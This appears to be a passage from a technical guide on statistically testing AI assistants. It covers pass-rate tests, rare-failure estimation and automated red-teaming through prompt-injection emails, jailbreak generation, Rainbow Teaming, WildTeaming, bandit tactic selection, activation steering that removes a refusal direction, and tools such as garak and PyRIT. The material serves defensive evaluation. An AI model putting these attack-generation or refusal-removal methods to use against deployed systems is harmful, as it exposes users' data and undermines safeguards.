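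This is one author's report on his own tool, and the experiment is much weaker than it appears from the headline figures. In the comparison of methods, every model passed every run. That probably explains why the sequential test stopped at exactly 22 runs each time, and it would have needed more runs for an agent that sometimes failed. The perfect pass rate also explains why pass-or-fail testing scored 0%, because there was no fall in the pass rate to detect.

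The 86% is hard to interpret because Bhardwaj did not introduce any known faults, so nobody can tell how many of the detections were real changes and how many were false alarms. He writes that experiments with deliberate faults are in preparation. The paper also reports the same result as 86% in one place and 79% or 80% in others.

A tester can use recorded runs to find a broken rule in the version that produced them, but not to learn how a new version will behave. Bhardwaj acknowledges that comparing versions requires fresh runs of the new one, so the 100% saving does not apply to the check that matters most before a release. He motivates the tool with agents that cost $5 to $15 per run, but an average 100-run check in his experiment cost 29 cents. Testers can use Wilson's interval and Wald's test, which are both decades old, without accepting the paper's claims about savings.

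### Comparing two versions

A company that already uses the assistant often wants to know whether an update has made it worse. The natural method is to run both versions and test whether the difference in pass rates is larger than chance would produce. This takes more runs than checking one version against a fixed θ, because both rates are now uncertain. If p_b is the old pass rate, p_c the new one and δ the difference between them, Bhardwaj gives the number of runs for each version as

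n = (z_α + z_β)² [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

With a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.28. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes about 215 runs of each version. A fall from 93% to 71%, the example that opens his paper, takes about 48.

His tool reports a fail only if the observed difference is statistically significant and at least δ. The second condition prevents a trivial change from blocking a release when the test is very large, but he leaves it out when calculating the test's power to detect a fall. If the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the tool will miss about half of such falls however many runs it makes. A tester who wants to catch a ten-point fall reliably has to set δ well below ten points. The tool is better at handling tests with too few runs. If it finds no significant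 difference, it reports a pass only if the test had enough runs to detect one, and otherwise returns inconclusive.

Using the same inputs for both versions makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the scores question by question and analysing the differences. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty from the noise. In his example, where the two models' scores have a 0.5 correlation, pairing reduces the variance by a third without extra model runs. For the email assistant, the tester would run the old and new versions on the same injected emails and compare their leak rates email by email.

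Miller also shows that a table of scores can easily mislead. Two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, take three tests, and Dreadnought scores about three points higher on two of them. In a paired analysis, the only statistically significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third test, which has 5,000 questions. Under his example assumptions, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time requires about 969 independent questions.

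### Running many tests at once

A release suite may contain dozens of statistical assertions. If each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of failing a good system, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Developers who see false alarms in most builds will soon start to ignore them.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to prevent this. For each test, the tester calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this bad if the system meets the requirement. The tester then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the smallest counts as a failure if it is at or below 0.05/20, the next if it is at or below 0.05/19, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its limit and reports no further failures.

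The correction makes it harder to declare a failure, which a security team may not want. It also isn't needed to prevent wrongly passing the whole suite if every test must pass. A system that violates a requirement can then pass the suite only if the test of that requirement wrongly passes, and adding 19 other tests doesn't make that more likely.

A wrong pass becomes more likely when developers try many versions and release whichever one passes. Suppose they test 20 versions of a prompt that all fall just short of θ, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again with fresh runs and base the release decision only on those results.

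### Repeats of one prompt say little about other prompts

The calculations so far apply to one email run many times, or to many emails drawn separately and run once each. Testers often do something in between, such as running ten emails 100 times each, and treat the results as 1,000 independent runs, which can lead to serious errors.

In a large collection of injected emails, 5% of the wordings might succeed on 40% of attempts and the rest never, giving an average leak rate of 2%. A tester who draws 1,000 different emails and runs each one once will almost certainly see leaks, but a tester who draws ten emails and runs each one 100 times has a 60% chance of picking only harmless wordings and seeing no leaks. Applying the rule of three to those 1,000 clean runs would then wrongly put the average leak rate below 0.3%.

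Miller's analysis explains why. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population and splits the variance of the average score into two parts. For n questions with K runs of each,

variance = [Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Var(x) measures how much the true rates differ between questions, and E(σ²) is the average variance between runs of the same question. Running each question more times reduces only the error contributed by E(σ²). In the email example, the typical error in the estimated leak rate is about 0.4 percentage points with 1,000 emails run once each, and about 2.8 points with ten emails run 100 times each, although both tests use 1,000 runs.

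Repeats are still useful for estimating the elicitation probability of each email, and when good inputs are scarce. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller finds that going from one run per question to two cuts the variance by a third and going to six cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

When results come in related groups, the correct margin of error has to allow for the similarity within each group. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If s_ic is the score of item i in group c, s̄ is the overall average, N is the total number of scores and SE is the ordinary standard error, then

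SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

The added term grows when items in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. If they always are, each group counts as a single observation. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test with each question translated into several languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one.

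*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, implements decades-old methods: clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests. Its documentation links the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on different questions about a shared passage. The same logic applies to both, though the size of the correction will depend on the test.

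When none of a tester's ten emails causes a leak, the results do not vary, so the clustered standard error is zero and does not reflect the real uncertainty. It is sounder to count emails instead of runs. With no leaks from ten emails, up to 26% of the wordings in the collection could still cause one.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that includes CAISI, addresses the same problem. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Each needs its own interval, and the one for generalised accuracy is wider because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

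NIST also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which separately estimate the variation between questions and between runs of one question. They can give narrower intervals but rest on more assumptions. Applied to 22 language models, the method revealed a difference between two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions on word problems about tables, and the reverse was true on logical fallacies. Two collections of injected emails could have identical average leak rates but differ in the same way, and the collection with a few highly effective wordings would be more useful to an attacker. The advice is voluntary, as is a related draft on test practices, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and open for comment until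 31 March 2026.

### The guarantee covers only the inputs sampled

A confidence level describes what would happen if the tester repeated the same sampling procedure. If 3,000 runs of one email produce no failures, the 0.1% bound applies to that email, in that inbox, with those settings. If the tester instead draws 3,000 emails at random from a collection, runs each once and sees no failures, the bound applies to the average failure rate across the collection. Miller's larger population of questions is hypothetical, so a tester has to argue that the sample represents it. That argument is plausible for employees' ordinary mail but not for emails written by an attacker.

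Suppose one wording in 10,000 in the collection succeeds on 40% of attempts and the others never do. The average leak rate is then 0.004%, and a tester who runs 3,000 randomly drawn emails once each has an 89% chance of seeing no leak. The tester would correctly conclude that the average leak rate is below 0.1%, but an attacker who has found the effective wording would still get the file on 40% of attempts.

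## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test run

A one-in-a-million failure happens on average once a day in a product that answers a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is n × p, where n is the number of queries and p is the probability that each one fails. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

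The rule of three implies that ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Measuring a rate that low takes many more runs, because the typical relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which would take about 100 million runs.

A failure of the email assistant can be rare because a given email triggers it only once in many attempts, or because very few emails trigger it at all. Importance sampling estimates how often a known input produces a rare output. Extreme-value forecasting uses tested inputs to estimate the risk from a much larger number of untested ones.

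### One request, 10,000 answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss by sampling only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge model scored the outputs from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful output.

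| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column counts a request that fails once in 10,000 attempts the same as one that fails half the time, so it shows how many requests can fail but not how often each one does. False alarms by the judge can also inflate it, because they add up over many samples. The two columns differ in both temperature and number of outputs, but the share of requests with a harmful output also rose steadily with more samples at temperature 1.

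More sampling changed the safety ranking too. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy outputs. With a few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more. A company that chose between them using a quick test could pick the model that fails on more requests in heavy use.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still reveals little about rates below one in 10,000. Importance sampling makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for having done so:

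1. Make a modified version of the model, called the proposal model, that fails more often on the input.
2. Draw k outputs from the proposal model and judge each one.
3. Give each failing output a weight, which is the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the proposal model would.
4. Add up the weights of the failing outputs and divide by k.

As a formula, for an input c and outputs x_1 to x_k,

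p̂(c) = (1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)] h(x_i)

Here p(x_i | c) is the output's probability under the original model, q(x_i | c) is its probability under the proposal model, and h(x_i) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the proposal model produces an output 100 times as often as the original model, each appearance has a weight of 1/100. The estimate is therefore correct on average, as long as the proposal model can produce every failure that the original can.

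Suppose the email assistant can leak the file in two ways. It copies the text with probability 0.009% and summarises it with probability 0.001%, so the true leak rate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The modified assistant does each of these on 10% of runs. A copied leak then has a weight of 0.00009/0.1 = 0.0009, and a summarised leak has a weight of 0.0001. In 500 runs of the modified assistant, the tester would see about 50 leaks of each kind:

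p̂ = (50 × 0.0009 + 50 × 0.0001) / 500 = 0.0001

This is the true rate. The same number of runs of the original assistant would have a 95% chance of showing no leak. The counts will vary, but the estimate's typical error is about 12%, and direct sampling would need about 700,000 runs to be as accurate. The method saves far fewer runs with real language models, because they have an enormous number of possible outputs and the weights vary much more.

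The method can also give a badly wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose the assistant can leak the file in a third way, by encoding it, with probability 0.01%, but the modified assistant does so only once in a million runs. The true leak rate is now 0.02%. In about 1,999 tests out of 2,000, the 500 runs will include no encoded leak, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the remaining test, one encoded leak with a weight of 100 will raise the estimate to about 20%. The estimates are still correct on average, but a tester who runs only one test will almost certainly get one that is too low.

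### Making a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues build the proposal model by activation steering, which changes the network's internal values, or activations, while it generates text. They average the activations over 128 harmful requests and, separately, over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusal, and removing part of it makes the model refuse less often.

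Removing more of the direction produces more failures, but it also makes the outputs less like the original model's, so the weights become more uneven. The researchers limit this unevenness by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by using the steered model for the first few tokens and the original for the rest. They choose these settings using 10% of the requests, then use the same proposal model for every request.

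In theory, the best proposal model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one sample would give the exact answer. Building such a model would require already knowing that answer, so the researchers approximate it as closely as they can.

With importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tried the method on 20 ordinary questions that might draw flattery and 20 that might draw invented facts. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

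The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, which are the main reason to use the method. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which contain only one failure on average when the rate is one in 10,000. They left out requests with no failures in those samples. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's failure probability at about five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any practical number of direct samples.

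### A less favourable rerun

Liu and colleagues reran the method on StrongREJECT requests with Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate and averaging five estimates. Their results were much worse:

| Type of request | Direct sampling, 10,000 outputs | Importance sampling | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% |
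| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% |

Direct sampling would probably have done better here. With 1,024 outputs, its typical error at these rates is about 19%, 16% and 62%, even without averaging five estimates.

This probably happened because the proposal model hardly failed more often than the original. Only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of its outputs were harmful, so the rerun lacked the extra failures the method depends on. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own and may not have found the best settings for this one. The result shows that the saving is not automatic, though it doesn't refute the original experiment. Before relying on an estimate, a tester should check that the proposal model fails much more often than the original.

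The paper's own method, weighted ensemble sampling, uses only the original model. It pauses generation at set points and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The best version had errors of 14%, 16% and 26% on the three types of request. In a test with a very small story-writing model and a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the gain was modest, and the better versions needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling.

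Importance samples collected under one definition of failure can give poor estimates under a broader one. In the story test, when Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, the error of the importance sampling estimate rose from 3% to 58%, because the proposal model rarely produced the newly included stories. A company that first counts only copied text as a leak and later adds paraphrases would need a new proposal model and new samples.

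### What a customer of a hosted model can do

Importance sampling needs access to the model's internals to steer it and to calculate the probability of each complete output. A company that runs its own model has this access, but a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't. Testing a similar open model instead would measure a different system. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, but their experiments cover only single answers from non-reasoning models. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works for an assistant that reads mail and calls tools.

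*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents a method for estimating how rare failing prompts are in a defined collection, using only prompts and responses. The method works in stages. The tester might keep the prompts with the worst 10% of responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as bad, keep the worst 10% of those, and so on. Three such stages reach responses with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The researchers used the method on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations.

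Eshra and colleagues looked for overlong answers on all 12 models and for repetitive ones on the open models. Both have a natural scale of severity, but a leak either happens or doesn't, so a tester of the email assistant would have to devise a score for near misses. The method also assumes that greedy decoding always gives the same response to a prompt, which isn't a safe assumption for a hosted model. Its prompts come from random points in another model's representation of tokens rather than from people, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how common the behaviour will be in use.

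### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a request affects the probability of failure. They used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. The researchers confirmed the general pattern by direct sampling on 100 of the requests, with 100 outputs each. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst paraphrase.

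Jones and colleagues use this variation between queries to make forecasts. They define worst-query risk as the highest elicitation probability among n queries:

worst-query risk = max p(x_i), for i = 1 to n

For the email assistant, this is the success rate of the most effective of the n emails. Aggregate risk is instead the chance of at least one failure when every query runs once. It can be high even if each query rarely causes a failure.

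To forecast the worst-query risk, the tester estimates the elicitation probability p of each query in a small evaluation set and converts it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a higher probability. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Among n future queries, the highest score should be near the point that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

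ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ_n)). The paper prints this formula for ψ_n with the wrong sign on b.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three known shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, whose tail gives this line. They chose it by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so the evidence for it has to come from how well the forecasts work.

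Suppose a tester tries 1,000 injected emails on the assistant. The best one succeeds on 1% of attempts and the tenth best on 0.1%. For simplicity, the tester draws the line through these two points alone. Every tenfold increase in the number of emails then divides −ln p for the best email by 1.5. Its forecast success rate rises from 1% among the 1,000 tested to about 4.6% among 10,000 emails, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

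### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a model to generate 100,000 queries for each substance, then used small random subsets to forecast the results for larger ones. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them, all of which are now old.

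| Forecast | Queries tested | Queries forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 900 | 90,000 | Within a factor of ten 86% of the time |
| Worst-query risk, all settings | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time, too low 34% of the time |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | Wrong by a factor of about 20 on average |

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high because it makes a product look safer than it is. The researchers' Gumbel method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, underestimated worst-query risk a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten, but some very large errors raised the average error across all settings to a factor of about 50.

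These figures are for the probability of one particular harmful sentence per substance, which a computer can calculate without sampling. The true probability of a harmful answer is higher, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers drew at least 100 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, though they covered at most 10,000 queries. When the worst query's probability rose from below 50% in the evaluation set to above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

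Importance sampling could supply the elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and report that this related forecast was reliable. The test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both. They also did not fit a tail, so their forecast assigns zero probability to a query worse than the worst one already seen.

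*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends this idea by training agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst result on a larger set. This would make the forecasts more useful, but the agents could still fail too often.

### Whether future queries will look like the test set

Jones and colleagues did not test whether their forecasts remain accurate when the queries after release come from a different source than those in the evaluation. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations give little information about how often a model will misbehave after release, partly because their inputs are unrepresentative. They therefore take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation and have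 the new model write the next response.

Williams and colleagues studied types of GPT-5.4 behaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release. In 92% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. This is useful for comparing versions, but predicting the direction of a change is much easier than predicting the rate itself. Eshra and colleagues point out that replaying conversations also loses precision when failures are very rare, so it improves the choice of queries without solving the problem of scale. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations to test with.

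The company with the email assistant could replay its employees' old mail, with their permission, to forecast how often ordinary messages will make the assistant fail. The archive would contain few attacks, if any. The company could add a collection of attacks, but the forecast would still not be an upper limit on what a determined attacker can achieve, because Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to what works.

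Errors by the judge distort these estimates just as they distort a direct count. Steering can make the distortion worse, because the judge is assessing a modified model's outputs, which may differ from those used to check the judge's accuracy.

The other way to look for rare failures is to search for inputs that cause them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding a failure does not tell you its probability. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by trying the wrong inputs. The objection about rarity matters less for the email assistant, because an attacker can also search for inputs that cause failures.

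## Generating attacks and test scenarios with a model

A tester can search for inputs that cause failures by having a language model write them. This is called red-team generation, and most versions of it repeat the same loop:

1. An attacker model writes a test input.
2. The system under test responds.
3. A judge decides whether the response is a failure.
4. The program keeps the inputs that caused failures, so that people can study them and reuse them in later tests.

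For the email assistant, the attacker model would write an email. The test program would put that email in a copy of the inbox, ask the assistant for a summary, and search outgoing mail for the marker.

### The original experiment

The loop comes from Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a large DeepMind model, and also used Gopher as the attacker. They gave the attacker the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued with 500,000 different questions. A classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) flagged the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

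The generated questions exposed problems that human testers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an existing collection of conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke chatbots. About 36% of the human testers' opening questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the generated ones, so the attacker model was better at finding inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies.

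Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the chatbot's reply was more offensive. The trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Training had favoured these questions because the chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it.

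The figures are no longer a good guide to current products. The chatbot was polite because of a written prompt, whereas developers now train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Newer attackers also disguise their requests and deliberately vary them, although the loop has hardly changed.

The 3.7% applies only to the questions this attacker wrote, and a different opening prompt would probably have changed it. The 40% is a different measure, because training had already steered the attacker towards questions that work.

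### Why generated attacks repeat themselves

Sampling from a model mostly returns its more probable texts, so thousands of generated emails may contain only a few ideas. Training the attacker to succeed makes this worse. If each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, the average reward is

Σ π(x) p(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes input x and p(x) is that input's elicitation probability. The attacker gets the highest possible average by writing the single most effective input every time. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Weakening the penalty gave them more successes and less variety.

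Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety during training. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and another model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If d_b(u) is the average distance between attacks on request b after u training updates, then

diversity retained = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

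After 24 updates, the attackers in three training runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, while their first-attempt success rates had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity rose at first, so an early check would have missed the decline.

Tava used only one attacker model and one small defending model. He also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the confidence intervals less reliable. The direction of the result is still believable, because *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) had already reported the same narrowing. In that study, keeping the attacker's word choice more random did little to make its strategies more varied.

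Like repeated runs of one email, repetitive attacks make a test look larger than it is. If 780 of 1,000 generated emails use the same trick and it works, the tester gets up to 780 failures but has found only one bug. Miller's clustered standard errors help, but only if the tester can tell which emails use the same trick.

The diversity of generated attacks is hard to measure. A measure based on shared words, such as self-BLEU, counts a reworded attack as new. Embeddings are better at recognising rewording, but *CoFiBreak* (2026) shows that the distance between them depends on what the attacker asks for as well as how they ask. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that distant embeddings don't guarantee different styles of attack or kinds of risk. Counting strategies from a fixed list is easier to interpret, but misses any strategy that isn't on the list.

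One remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. *CoFiBreak* uses such a reward and reports 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest rival method, for about $24 in model fees per training run. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward slightly reduced success on the kinds of task used in training and increased it on others, but training collapsed with some settings. Other remedies control what the attacker is asked to write.

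### Filling a grid of attack categories

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, give the attacker a grid to fill. The rows are ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and the columns are ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination. The search repeats four steps:

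1. Pick a prompt from the grid at random, and pick a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
2. Have the attacker model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one.
4. Run the new prompt on the target model and have a judge compare the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

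After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two small Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates are for the best prompts the search found, so they don't estimate how often a typical attack succeeds. The grid is more useful for showing which combinations have a working attack. When the researchers removed the check on wording, the success rate rose to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its strongest prompts in many cells.

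They also trained one of the Llama models to refuse 1,200 of the generated prompts. On 300 held-back prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran the whole search on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. Testing only with the held-back prompts would have made the problem look almost solved, so it is worth generating new attacks after a repair as well as replaying the old ones.

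For the email assistant, the rows could be the places where an attacker can hide instructions, such as the body of an email, an attachment or a calendar invitation. The columns could be what the attacker wants, such as a copy of the file, a forwarded message or a misleading summary. If a long search finds no working attack for a cell, that is some evidence that the assistant resists that combination. The grid gives no evidence about anything its designer left out. Each cell also stores only one prompt, which can hide a second weakness in the same cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises this limitation.

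### Recombining tactics that people have used

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a way to collect attack styles from real users instead of having someone think of them, as a grid requires. The researchers took about 16,850 harmful prompts that people had sent to public chatbots and listed 35 tactics by hand from a sample of about 200. GPT-4 then searched the full set for these and other tactics and found 105,438 examples. The researchers merged similar ones, which left 5,688 distinct tactics.

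To create an attack, the program gives an attacker model a harmful request and a random selection of tactics to combine. Two filters remove attacks that no longer match the request or have become harmless.

To measure how many different attacks a method can find, the researchers gave each method 30 attempts per request. They calculated the share of requests for which it found at least one distinct successful attack, at least two, and so on up to five, then averaged the five shares. A method that finds exactly one successful attack for every request therefore scores 20%.

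AutoDAN, which evolves new attacks from human-written jailbreaks, succeeded on roughly 90% of requests to the open models but scored only 19% to 20% for finding several attacks. On the same measure, PAIR, in which a model repeatedly revises an attack, scored 60% to 65%, and WildTeaming scored 87% to 89%. On an early version of GPT-4, PAIR and WildTeaming had almost the same ordinary success rate, at 79% and 80%, but PAIR scored 45% for finding several attacks and WildTeaming scored 60%.

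### Learning which combinations to try

WildTeaming picks its tactics at random, without using the results of earlier attempts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. A bandit has to balance using options that have worked before against trying options it has little data on.

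The researchers, who work at Capital One, used about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics from the WildTeaming project. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than eight trillion ways, so the program can try only a tiny fraction. For each attempt, it draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network predicts how well each will work. The network gives every combination a mean score μ and an uncertainty σ, and the program draws a random score from the corresponding bell curve:

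r ~ N(μ, σ²)

The program uses the combination with the highest draw. A combination with a mediocre but very uncertain prediction is sometimes chosen, which keeps the search from settling too early. The attacker model then writes the attack, the target responds, and the judge's verdict is used to update the network. Once a combination succeeds, the program does not use it again.

A setting controls how much the bandit explores. The researchers ran 10,000 attempts with each method on three open-weight models. These are the results for Llama-3-70B:

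| Method | Success rate | Successful attacks | Different harmful requests among them | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (WildTeaming) | 8.8% | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Bandit, more exploration | 15.5% | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Bandit, less exploration | 45.0% | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

With less exploration, the bandit found five times as many successful attacks as random choice, but they covered only 22% more requests. With more exploration, it found far fewer successes but covered 53% more requests than random choice. More exploration is better for a tester who wants to know where a system is weak, while less exploration suits a developer who needs many examples of a known weakness for training. Success rates on the other two targets followed the same pattern. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 25% with random choice, 36% with more exploration and 57% with less.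 On Llama-3.3-70B, the corresponding rates were 18%, 25% and 56%.

The bandit's training on Mistral-7B partly transferred to Llama-3-70B. Without further training, the bandit succeeded on 18% to 25% of attempts against the larger model, at least twice the rate of random choice. A company might save money by training a bandit on a cheap model, then using it to test an expensive one.

Zymet and colleagues also report success on 93% of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, against Llama-3-70B. The best rival method scored 67%. But they allowed up to 150 attempts per request, so a method that succeeded on only 2% of independent attempts would score 95%. The experiments used older models and a judge that makes mistakes, and each comparison with WildTeaming took roughly 70 to 120 hours of GPU time. The researchers suggest adapting the method to indirect prompt injection but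 did not try it.

For a specific product like the email assistant, the grid is probably the best place to start. It shows what the tester has not yet covered, and it doesn't need a large collection of tactics. Most tactics in such a collection would come from chatbot users rather than people hiding instructions in emails. A bandit is worthwhile when random attacks succeed too rarely to be informative.

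### Ready-made tools

Testers can use existing open-source tools instead of building the loop themselves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes several that are widely used and divide the work in slightly different ways.

Nvidia's garak scans a language model for known weaknesses. It has dozens of categories of probes, which contain the attacks. Detectors check the model's responses, and a harness runs the whole test.

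Microsoft's PyRIT focuses more on modifying an attack before it is sent. Its converters can translate the attack, encode it or wrap it in a role-play story, and the tester can combine several converters. Scorers then use either a language model or the tester's own code to return a true-or-false verdict, a rating or a category.

Testers using promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, write a configuration file that lists the test cases and the systems to call. Plugins generate the attacks, and an automatic grader scores the responses.

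Because the parts are separate, a tester can replace one and keep the rest. To test the email assistant with PyRIT, the tester would write code that delivers each attack in an email and a scorer that searches outgoing mail for the marker. Sending the attacks as messages from the employee would test direct injection and jailbreaks, but not attacks that arrive in an outsider's email. Converted copies of one attack should not count as separate attacks.

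### An agent that runs the attacks

These tools still require someone to choose the attacks and set them up. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode present an agent that does this from a plain-language description of what to test. In a case study, the agent tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout with 68 harmful or biased goals, three attack methods and five options for transforming the text, including leaving it unchanged. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone writing code.

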